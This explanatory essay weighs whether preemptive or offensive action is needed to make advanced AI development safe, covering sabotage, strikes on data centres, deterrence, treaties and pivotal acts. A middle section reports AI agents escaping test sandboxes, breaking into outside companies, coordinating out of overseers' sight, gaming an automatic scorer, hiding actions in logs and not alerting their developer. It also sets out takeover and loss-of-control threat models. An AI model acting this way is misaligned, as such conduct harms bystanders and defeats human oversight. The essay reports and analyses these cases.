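# Is preemptive or offensive action needed to make advanced AI development safe?

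## What counts as preemptive or offensive action in AI?

In this debate, preemptive or offensive action means any step that a government, a company or a private person takes to hinder, damage or overpower somebody else's work on advanced AI. Such steps range from a government refusing to sell computer chips to a rival to a government bombing the buildings where the chips run. Several AI companies in the United States openly aim to build systems that would outperform people at most or all intellectual work, and some organisations elsewhere want to do the same. Some observers think that success would endanger every country that did not control the project, while others think it would endanger everybody, including the builders. Both groups have to ask whether outsiders should stop such a project before it succeeds, and how.

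Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Neither term has a precise threshold. That paper sets the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is much easier to achieve. A few researchers say AGI already exists. This ambiguity matters because a government that threatened to attack any rival close to AGI would leave the rival unsure what it must not do.

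Most arguments for force start from one of two fears. The first is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It finds that experts disagree, with some thinking this implausible and others thinking it likely enough to need attention now. The second fear is of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely. They think it not at all clear that AI could provide such a lead, since the holder would first have to make retaliation bearable. A government that fears such a lead might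 still act on the possibility.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To make one, a developer needs compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. Staff first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. The main training run, called pre-training, comes next. The model is a network of simple connected units, and the training software adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding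 good answers, before the company uses it or provides it to customers. The finished model is stored as a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

An attacker can cut off the supply of chips, a large share of which, for advanced chips, comes from Taiwan. He can also wreck the data centre or its power supply, disrupt the training run, or steal or erase the model's weights. Weights are harder to erase if the developer keeps copies in several places. With such copies, the model can also survive the destruction of a data centre.

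Developers have also become less dependent on any one site. They can now spread training over several data centres, and recent improvements have come more from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use than from larger models. A developer can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a smaller model on its answers. This is called distillation. Because it requires a stronger model to learn from, it helps followers catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier.

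The buildings are still easy to spot, though. *Data Center Warfare*, an analysis from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, considers a future in which much economic activity depends on a few dozen giant data centre campuses. Most of those serving the United States and China would be inside those countries' borders, which would protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

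### Preemptive and preventive action

Preemptive action is force against an attack that the defender believes is about to happen, as when a man in a bar draws back his fist and the drinker beside him shoves him before he can swing. Preventive action is force against a danger that the actor expects later, used before the danger becomes harder to stop. For example, a man hears in January that a neighbour he is on bad terms with plans to buy a fierce dog in the spring, so he climbs the fence and smashes the kennel. Most people would forgive the shove, but fewer would forgive smashing the kennel, because the neighbour might have changed his mind or bought a gentler dog, and there was plenty of time to talk.

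Writers on AI often call a proposal preemptive when it is preventive. Someone who suggests disabling a rival's data centre usually fears what the rival might do later with a system that does not yet exist, rather than an imminent attack. Patell and Guest use the accurate word when they discuss the risk that other governments will take preventive action against the United States.

The line between preemption and prevention is disputed. Lawyers speak of imminence, but its legal meaning is itself contested. The philosopher Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that a war is preemptive if the enemy is otherwise certain to violate people's rights without justification, regardless of how soon. If a rival were certain to conquer its neighbours with superintelligence five years from now, an attack on its project would be closer to preemption than to prevention under Vergara's test.

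In practice, that certainty is missing. Patell and Guest point out that America's adversaries may doubt whether AI can confer a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. An attack on an AI project under those conditions is preventive by both Vergara's test and the ordinary one.

That could change, perhaps quickly. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, a project that looked harmless might soon become overwhelming. CNAS also allows that there may be no distinct or observable moment when AGI arrives, in which case a government might not know whether it was acting years before AGI arrived or days after.

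The vocabulary of attack and defence also fits loss of control rather badly. A developer who wishes nobody harm may still build something he cannot stop. Outsiders who intervene against him are more like a guest who takes a drunk's car keys than like an attacker.

### The measures in order of severity

The possible measures run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the gravest.

1. Export controls. A government forbids its companies to sell a rival advanced chips. The purpose is to hold back the rival's AI, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, makes plain. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and experts estimate that by 2030 the number could rise to millions.
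2. Espionage. Spies or hackers copy a rival's weights or methods. The rival's project continues unharmed, but its lead shrinks.
3. Covert sabotage. An insider or a hacker secretly spoils a training run or damages equipment, and hopes that the victim will blame a fault.
4. Open cyberattack. The attacker disables computers or power supplies over a network and makes no effort to hide it, perhaps because he wants the victim to take it as a warning.
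5. Strikes on data centres, with missiles, drones or bombs.
6. War between the states concerned, whether the attacker planned it or a smaller attack led to it.

The steps are ranked by how much they destroy and how likely the victim is to retaliate. The ranking is a poor guide to effectiveness, since a tight chip embargo might delay a project by years and a bungled hack by only a few hours. The steps can also overlap, because a victim who traces covert sabotage to its source may treat it as an open attack. Export controls and espionage destroy nothing, and many people would not call them offensive. They are on the list because anyone who argues for force has to explain why these milder measures would not be enough.

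Strikes on data centres have already happened in war. Early in the 2026 Gulf conflict, Iran struck two Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and on March 11 a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to an Iranian bank. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the Iranian strikes did moderate damage but caused extensive disruption, including to banking. They are evidence that a belligerent will target data centres, but not examples of an attack meant to stop somebody from developing AGI.

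Attacks of that second kind are still only ideas, but mainstream institutions now discuss them. A CNAS study by Jacob Stokes recommends that the American government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the study as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Stokes is more wary than that headline suggests. The French technology site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling such strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

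### Who acts

The same measure means something different depending on who takes it. A company might act against its competitors. The most ambitious version of this is the pivotal act, a single action, usually imagined as done with a safe AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. A state might act alone, on its own judgement of the danger. A coalition of states might act under a treaty that defines in advance what its members may do and when. A private person might attack a building or the people who work in it, without any public authority.

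An attack on an AI company can be hard to distinguish from an attack on a state. In the United States, companies rather than governments now have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, but Patell and Guest doubt that foreign governments will give much weight to the difference. The American military has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, and the ties may grow closer. Rivals may also assume ties that don't exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An attacker who thinks this way will see a company's data centre as a government target, and the government of the country where it stands will probably view an attack on it similarly.

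### Four positions

Some people want their own country or alliance to build the most powerful AI first and then block others from building dangerous systems. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That proposal covers only the race, and advocates of racing disagree about what the winner should do to the losers.

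Another camp would deter rivals by threatening sabotage. Delaney summarises the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*: great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, so they will attack its data centres or power supply, with cyberattacks or explosives, to stop it. Advocates call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

In a third approach, states would agree not to build certain systems, or not to build them until they know how to control them. They would also accept verification, so that each could check that the others were complying.

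Some analysts would avoid both the race and the threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of how the technology evolves. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* includes a related case for restraint, based on the view that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence as long as American nuclear deterrence holds.

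These positions overlap, and a single proposal can combine negotiated limits with the use or threat of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes agreed limits, but its Article XII also provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. The accompanying notes accept narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, after all other diplomacy has failed. The drafters call this deterrence core to the treaty's effectiveness. They spell it out partly to prevent misuse, by describing when force is acceptable and requiring it to stop once the threat is gone. Conversely, a government may threaten to sabotage a rival's project to get the rival to negotiate, and count the threat a success only if the two sides sign an agreement.

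## Why do some people think force may be needed?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the best-known case for threatening force. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The case rests on four premises, which other writers accept in varying degrees:

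1. If people lose control of a sufficiently powerful AI anywhere, the result harms everyone.
2. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower all the others.
3. The chance to stop such a project closes before the danger is plain.
4. Voluntary restraint fails, because one defector is enough to defeat it.

Premises 1 and 2 give a government outside the project reason to fear the AI whether it escapes its makers or obeys them, so the government doesn't need to know which will happen. Premise 3 is the reason it can't wait for proof, and premise 4 is the reason it can't just ask everyone to stop. An argument for attacking needs one more premise, that the attack would work and would do less harm than it prevented. Without that premise, a government could accept the other four and have a motive to attack but no usable way to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues assert the first part,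 that an attack would work, because they consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage.

### A loss of control anywhere

An accident in one company's data centre could affect everyone because software can copy itself. Rendall and colleagues note that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. An AI whose goals differed from its makers' would therefore have reason to spread over the internet, resist being switched off, and persuade people to help it. It could do harm without malice, and they quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill for a green energy project but has nothing against ants.

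Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research themselves and each generation builds the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take one year. Developers could not test the later stages without running the risk they wanted to study, and a failure might leave nobody able to try again. They think a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control. They note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than one in ten.

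Specialists disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or higher. Such an AI need not be superintelligent, and people might still be able to regain control of it, so the figure is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Several incidents in 2026 supplied more direct evidence. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, could exploit software flaws. According to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, it had reduced their safeguards because it thought the test environment was isolated. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised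 me*, describes what she and other outside investigators found. Some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined in the attack. Most were looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could fool it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, and some disguised their actions in the logs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but that none alerted OpenAI.

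Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models, also during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the real internet open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran the episode with stronger hints that it was not in a simulation, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later imitation of the incident, it did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Yet Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to escape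 oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf disputes the usual account of the Hugging Face attack and blames neglected basic engineering. She says that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. She has a good point about prevention, and Anthropic likewise believes that proper isolation would have stopped its own four incidents. But bad isolation doesn't explain what the agents did once they got out. Nor does it explain a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model used it to take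 unauthorised actions. Why the models behave this way remains unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and employs Cotra, says that outsiders would need far deeper access to models and training data to find root causes.

The break-ins support part of premise 1, since they show that today's agents will go beyond their limits to finish a task, sometimes in large groups, and that the damage can fall on bystanders. None of the incidents was a loss of control by the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. The agents were trying to pass a test, and people stopped them. Cotra nevertheless considers the Hugging Face attack more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to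 keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and she doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

None of this is yet a reason to attack anyone. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in, and a foreign government trying to stop the break-in by bombing its source would have known even less.

### Sole control of superintelligence

If the AI instead obeys its owner, it could give a state either of two levels of advantage described by Hendrycks and colleagues. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove nuclear deterrence. AI might locate every missile submarine and mobile land launcher, or run a missile defence that nothing could get through. Only the monopoly would be a decisive advantage,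 and they compare its holder to the conquistadors among the Aztecs.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could enable any state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion. Even a huge lead in wealth or conventional arms would not let an AI-enabled power conquer a nuclear-armed one. It would need either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

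A disarming strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. Fearon gives no figures, but if an operation had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about 37% of the time. A cleverer planner could improve the odds of every step, but the defender can keep adding steps by multiplying decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, or keeping missile submarines in Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where no enemy navy can hunt them. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs another way, such as by smuggling them in as traffickers do with drugs.

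Rendall and colleagues are not reassured. They suggest that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them, and that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon anticipates this argument and calls it Calvinball, after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if we can assume AI will have every power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere, at once and by force. He means this as a reason to stop arguing that way, but someone who already believed premise 1 might take it as a reason to use force.

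His doubts apply only to states with well-hidden nuclear weapons, which most countries don't have. He grants that AI might help an attacker seize disputed territory, for example if China tried to take Taiwan. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own. His chapter therefore weakens premise 2 considerably but doesn't weaken premise 1.

Even without nuclear weapons, it takes time to turn good ideas into power. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, supply chains and trained units, all of which involve many people who disagree. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple netting. He also points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan, and not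 for lack of military strength.

A lead may also be short. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage fleeting, and distillation already lets followers acquire some of a leader's abilities. This weakens premise 2 but strengthens premise 1, because the more easily secrets leak, the more developers could cause the accident.

A mistaken belief in decisive advantage can start a war as easily as a correct one, so Premise 2 may be more useful for predicting an attack than for justifying one. In the same collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and Miles Brundage warns that a state which thought its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Weisiger thinks preventive war over AGI should be unlikely unless leaders accept exaggerated claims about the technology.

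### A closing window

Premise 3 is that a government would not have time to watch a rival's project and act only when it became dangerous, though it might reasonably prefer to. If AI systems took over AI research, the dangerous stage might arrive within months, and outsiders might not notice. Rendall and colleagues observe that before then, leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

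The strongest recent evidence that AI progress is accelerating is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. On an index that combines many test scores, it found that the models' yearly gain had risen from about 15 points to about 29 since October 2025. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

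Four fifths of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on METR's figures AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of that scenario. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

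The same group had been much calmer shortly before. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In mid-August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly moved. Less than three months later, a single study of one company changed all their minds. They may well be right to update so far, but a forecast that can shift this much so quickly is a poor basis for deciding when to launch a military strike.

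The evidence from Google DeepMind is more mixed. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that AI agents at the lab now control an undisclosed share of its compute and use it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on Gemini, said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

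The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term there covers AI that helps scientists to design and debug its successors, so both remarks can be true. AI is speeding up research at some companies, perhaps a lot, but nobody has shown recursive self-improvement that runs without people.

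The second half of premise 3, that outsiders would not see the danger in time, seems better supported than the first. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce an estimate that ranges from barely any acceleration to almost a tripling. Foreign intelligence services would normally have less information. This difficulty is a reason to act early, but it is equally a reason to think that an early attack might target a project that was never going to succeed.

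### One defector is enough

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would collapse because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the pause. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so it would continue too.

The more developers build superintelligence, the greater the chance that at least one causes a disaster. If five build it independently and each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 23%. With ten developers, it is about 40%. If four of the original five withdrew, a 5% chance would remain.

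The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they probably aren't, because developers use similar methods and read one another's papers. If all five would fail for the same reason or not at all, the total risk is 5%. If the risks only partly overlap, the total is between 5% and 23%. The calculation also assumes that all five developers go on to finish, whatever happens to the first.

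The risk from having several AI developers is a weaker argument for force than it seems. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 23%. An attack that permanently removed one of them would lower it to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. That reduction of four percentage points has to be weighed against the risk of war. If the attack also frightened the other four into hurrying, and each one's chance of disaster rose from 5% to 7%, the total would be about 25%, higher than before. The attack would lower the total risk of an AI disaster only if each remaining developer's chance stayed below about 6.2%.

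Developers may also differ in judgement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each imperfectly estimates whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on whoever errs most towards optimism. For example, suppose the true value of launching a system is −1, and each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer will wrongly think the launch beneficial about 16% of the time. With five equally careful developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 58%.

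Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI development, where the least cautious developer may decide for everyone. It applies just as well to preventive attack, so it is a reason to be suspicious of lone attackers as well as lone developers. If five governments each decide alone whether a harmless foreign project is dangerous enough to destroy, the most alarmed one will decide for the rest, and the more governments have the means to attack, the more likely a mistaken attack becomes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by following a majority vote.

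Premise 4 also leaves out the options between voluntary restraint and force. In 2026 employees of the major Western AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the total at over 1,350. The signatories seem to agree that no company can safely slow down alone, but they conclude that everyone needs a verifiable agreement. Rendall and colleagues also question whether China, the most feared defector, is defecting. They argue that it does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing to superintelligence, at least in public.

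### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives a more general version of the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used one, and cities could not have survived.

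Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing gravely illegal things, there is no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody. He therefore sees two general remedies: much stronger global governance and much stronger preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop them before they complete a catastrophic act. As an extreme example of such policing, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He argues that a society without such powers might not survive if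 a black ball turned up, but he doesn't recommend building this system now and admits that a despot could abuse it.

An obvious objection is that surveillance meant to prevent a catastrophe could cause one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow, and the freedom tag would provide much of the surveillance such a regime would need. Policing individuals also wouldn't restrain governments, even though Bostrom himself describes a kind of black ball that tempts great powers to strike first. And the hypothesis describes the danger if the urn contains a black ball without estimating how likely that is, so it isn't enough on its own to settle how much liberty people should give up for protection.

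Applied to AI, the hypothesis supports worldwide surveillance of computing, not just an attack on a data centre. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, destroying today's giant facilities would only postpone the problem, and anyone who relied on force would have to keep up the surveillance indefinitely. Somebody would have to run that system, and Fearon, writing about hypothetical AI with godlike powers, doubts that any safeguards would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such AI.

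## Could one developer use a safe AI to stop all the others?

A company that got far enough ahead might be able to use the first safe AGI to stop its rivals itself, without waiting for governments to restrain them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "pivotal act" for this. It is one answer to the worry that a single defector can ruin a voluntary pause, because it doesn't require rivals to agree to stop.

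### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a page on a website where Yudkowsky and his colleagues explained their terms, defines the phrase as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, but since late 2021 researchers have used it only for good events. The definition is strict so that nobody can call a project pivotal just because it might help a little. The page compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that ends in catastrophe. Anything that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but wouldn't count. Curing cancer wouldn't count either, because the dealing would go on as before.

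The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed, so that each copy does about 27 years of thinking in a day. The copies would still have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what its makers intend, but they would no longer be in a hurry. People who use the phrase usually mean that the leading developer forcibly shuts down every other AGI project, and this is the version people argue about. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suggests that they mostly picked up the phrase from context, especially after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021, and never read the definition.

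### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky gives the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone unless something changes. He argues that developers must align the first dangerously capable AI correctly on the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone, and that they have limited time to do it. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

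A safe but weak AI wouldn't stop other developers from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe too, but building one doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The leading developer has to do something big enough to stop all the others while it still has few or no rivals.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which developers train AI. He imagines an AGI building tiny machines that find and destroy them all. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it because it slightly overestimates how powerful the AI would have to be, and because he thinks every real candidate is too shocking for polite discussion.

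The AI has to be strong enough to defeat every rival and safe enough to trust, and much of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argues that these requirements conflict. People can't stop their rivals unaided, because the rivals resist and are about as clever as they are, and a weak AI probably wouldn't change that. The AI must therefore find a plan that its owners could not have found, which they may also struggle to check. They can't train it by letting it fail repeatedly, because the rest of the world would notice the first failure. Yudkowsky also doesn't think they could give it only the necessary skills, since an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He compares running such a system to running a nuclear core that melts down unless its designers have got the safeguards right.

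He would count an AI as a success if it completed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nobody is on course to achieve even that, so he sees the pivotal act as the least that would work rather than a plan with good prospects. Someone outside the company would probably see the plan as a threat, and a government that learned of those odds would have a strong reason to use military force to stop it.

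### What the plan does to the people who hold it

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, considers how outsiders would react to such a plan. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he rejects the conclusion that the first company with a safe AGI should attack the rest. He had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, but was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to accept it.

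Most of his objections apply years before any AGI exists:

1. A company that means to overpower everyone else must hire people who are comfortable with that. Other institutions will find them hard to trust and won't want to work with them.
2. As the company grows, its staff will stop trusting one another. A new employee with ordinary opinions will look like someone who might betray the plan.
3. If the team does get a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the company down or prepare a defence. It may then do something rash.
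4. The act itself is dangerous, because an AI that invades other people's property to destroy their hardware might also be deceiving its owners.
5. Other companies will race harder, since they expect the winner to take control of the future and impose its own ideas about safety.
6. Employees who leave will spread word of the plan. Rivals will then fear for their physical safety, and frightened people take more risks.

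In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the chief executive should also be nervous, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might walk out with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against his employer.

Critch offers no cases to support these predictions about how people would behave. A simple game in *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* gives some support to his point about racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. The developer who builds the first friendly AI gains more from it than the other does.

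Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, and the first friendly AI is worth 0.5 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. If the winner takes control of all further AI development, the world runs the 20% risk only once, however many developers race. A developer whose rival is racing can then expect 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.04 if it stays out. If it joins, with an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.08, so it joins. Now suppose the winner leaves the loser alone and each project carries its own 20% risk. Joining would raise the total risk to 36%, and the developer could expect only 0.64 × 0.35 − 0.36, or about −0.14, so it would do better to stay out.

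So the prospect of a pivotal act can lead a developer to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. In Yudkowsky's favour, if both developers race, the act keeps the total risk at 20% instead of 36%. But this assumes that racing doesn't make either developer careless, and Critch's main worry is that it would.

One reader of Critch's later post thought the company's intentions hardly mattered, because a company with a truly aligned AGI could ask it what to do. The AGI would talk its owners out of an unwise pivotal act or into a necessary one. That might prevent rash use of the AGI, but it wouldn't help in the years beforehand, when rivals would be reacting to the plan without any AGI to reassure them.

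### Many actors instead of one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch says that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He would use them against an AI that had escaped onto the internet, or against an irresponsible country that was developing AGI unsafely. But he opposes AI companies planning to do this themselves. Long before a company has AGI, it will probably have AI that can do surprising things. It can show these to influential outsiders who doubted the danger, and they can then help bring in regulation.

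*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* develops this into an alternative in which humanity may still need to change course sharply, but many institutions could each make part of the change. Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Some states and companies would design the emitters, and others would install them in their own territory. He argues that this would be safer because it would happen piecemeal, and easier because nobody would appear to be seizing the world, but he does not predict that it would succeed.

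Yudkowsky replied under the post, asking who would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague plan can easily sound gentler than it is. He had already dismissed Critch's emergency devices as obviously impossible in real life. He suggested that Critch start with something much simpler, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

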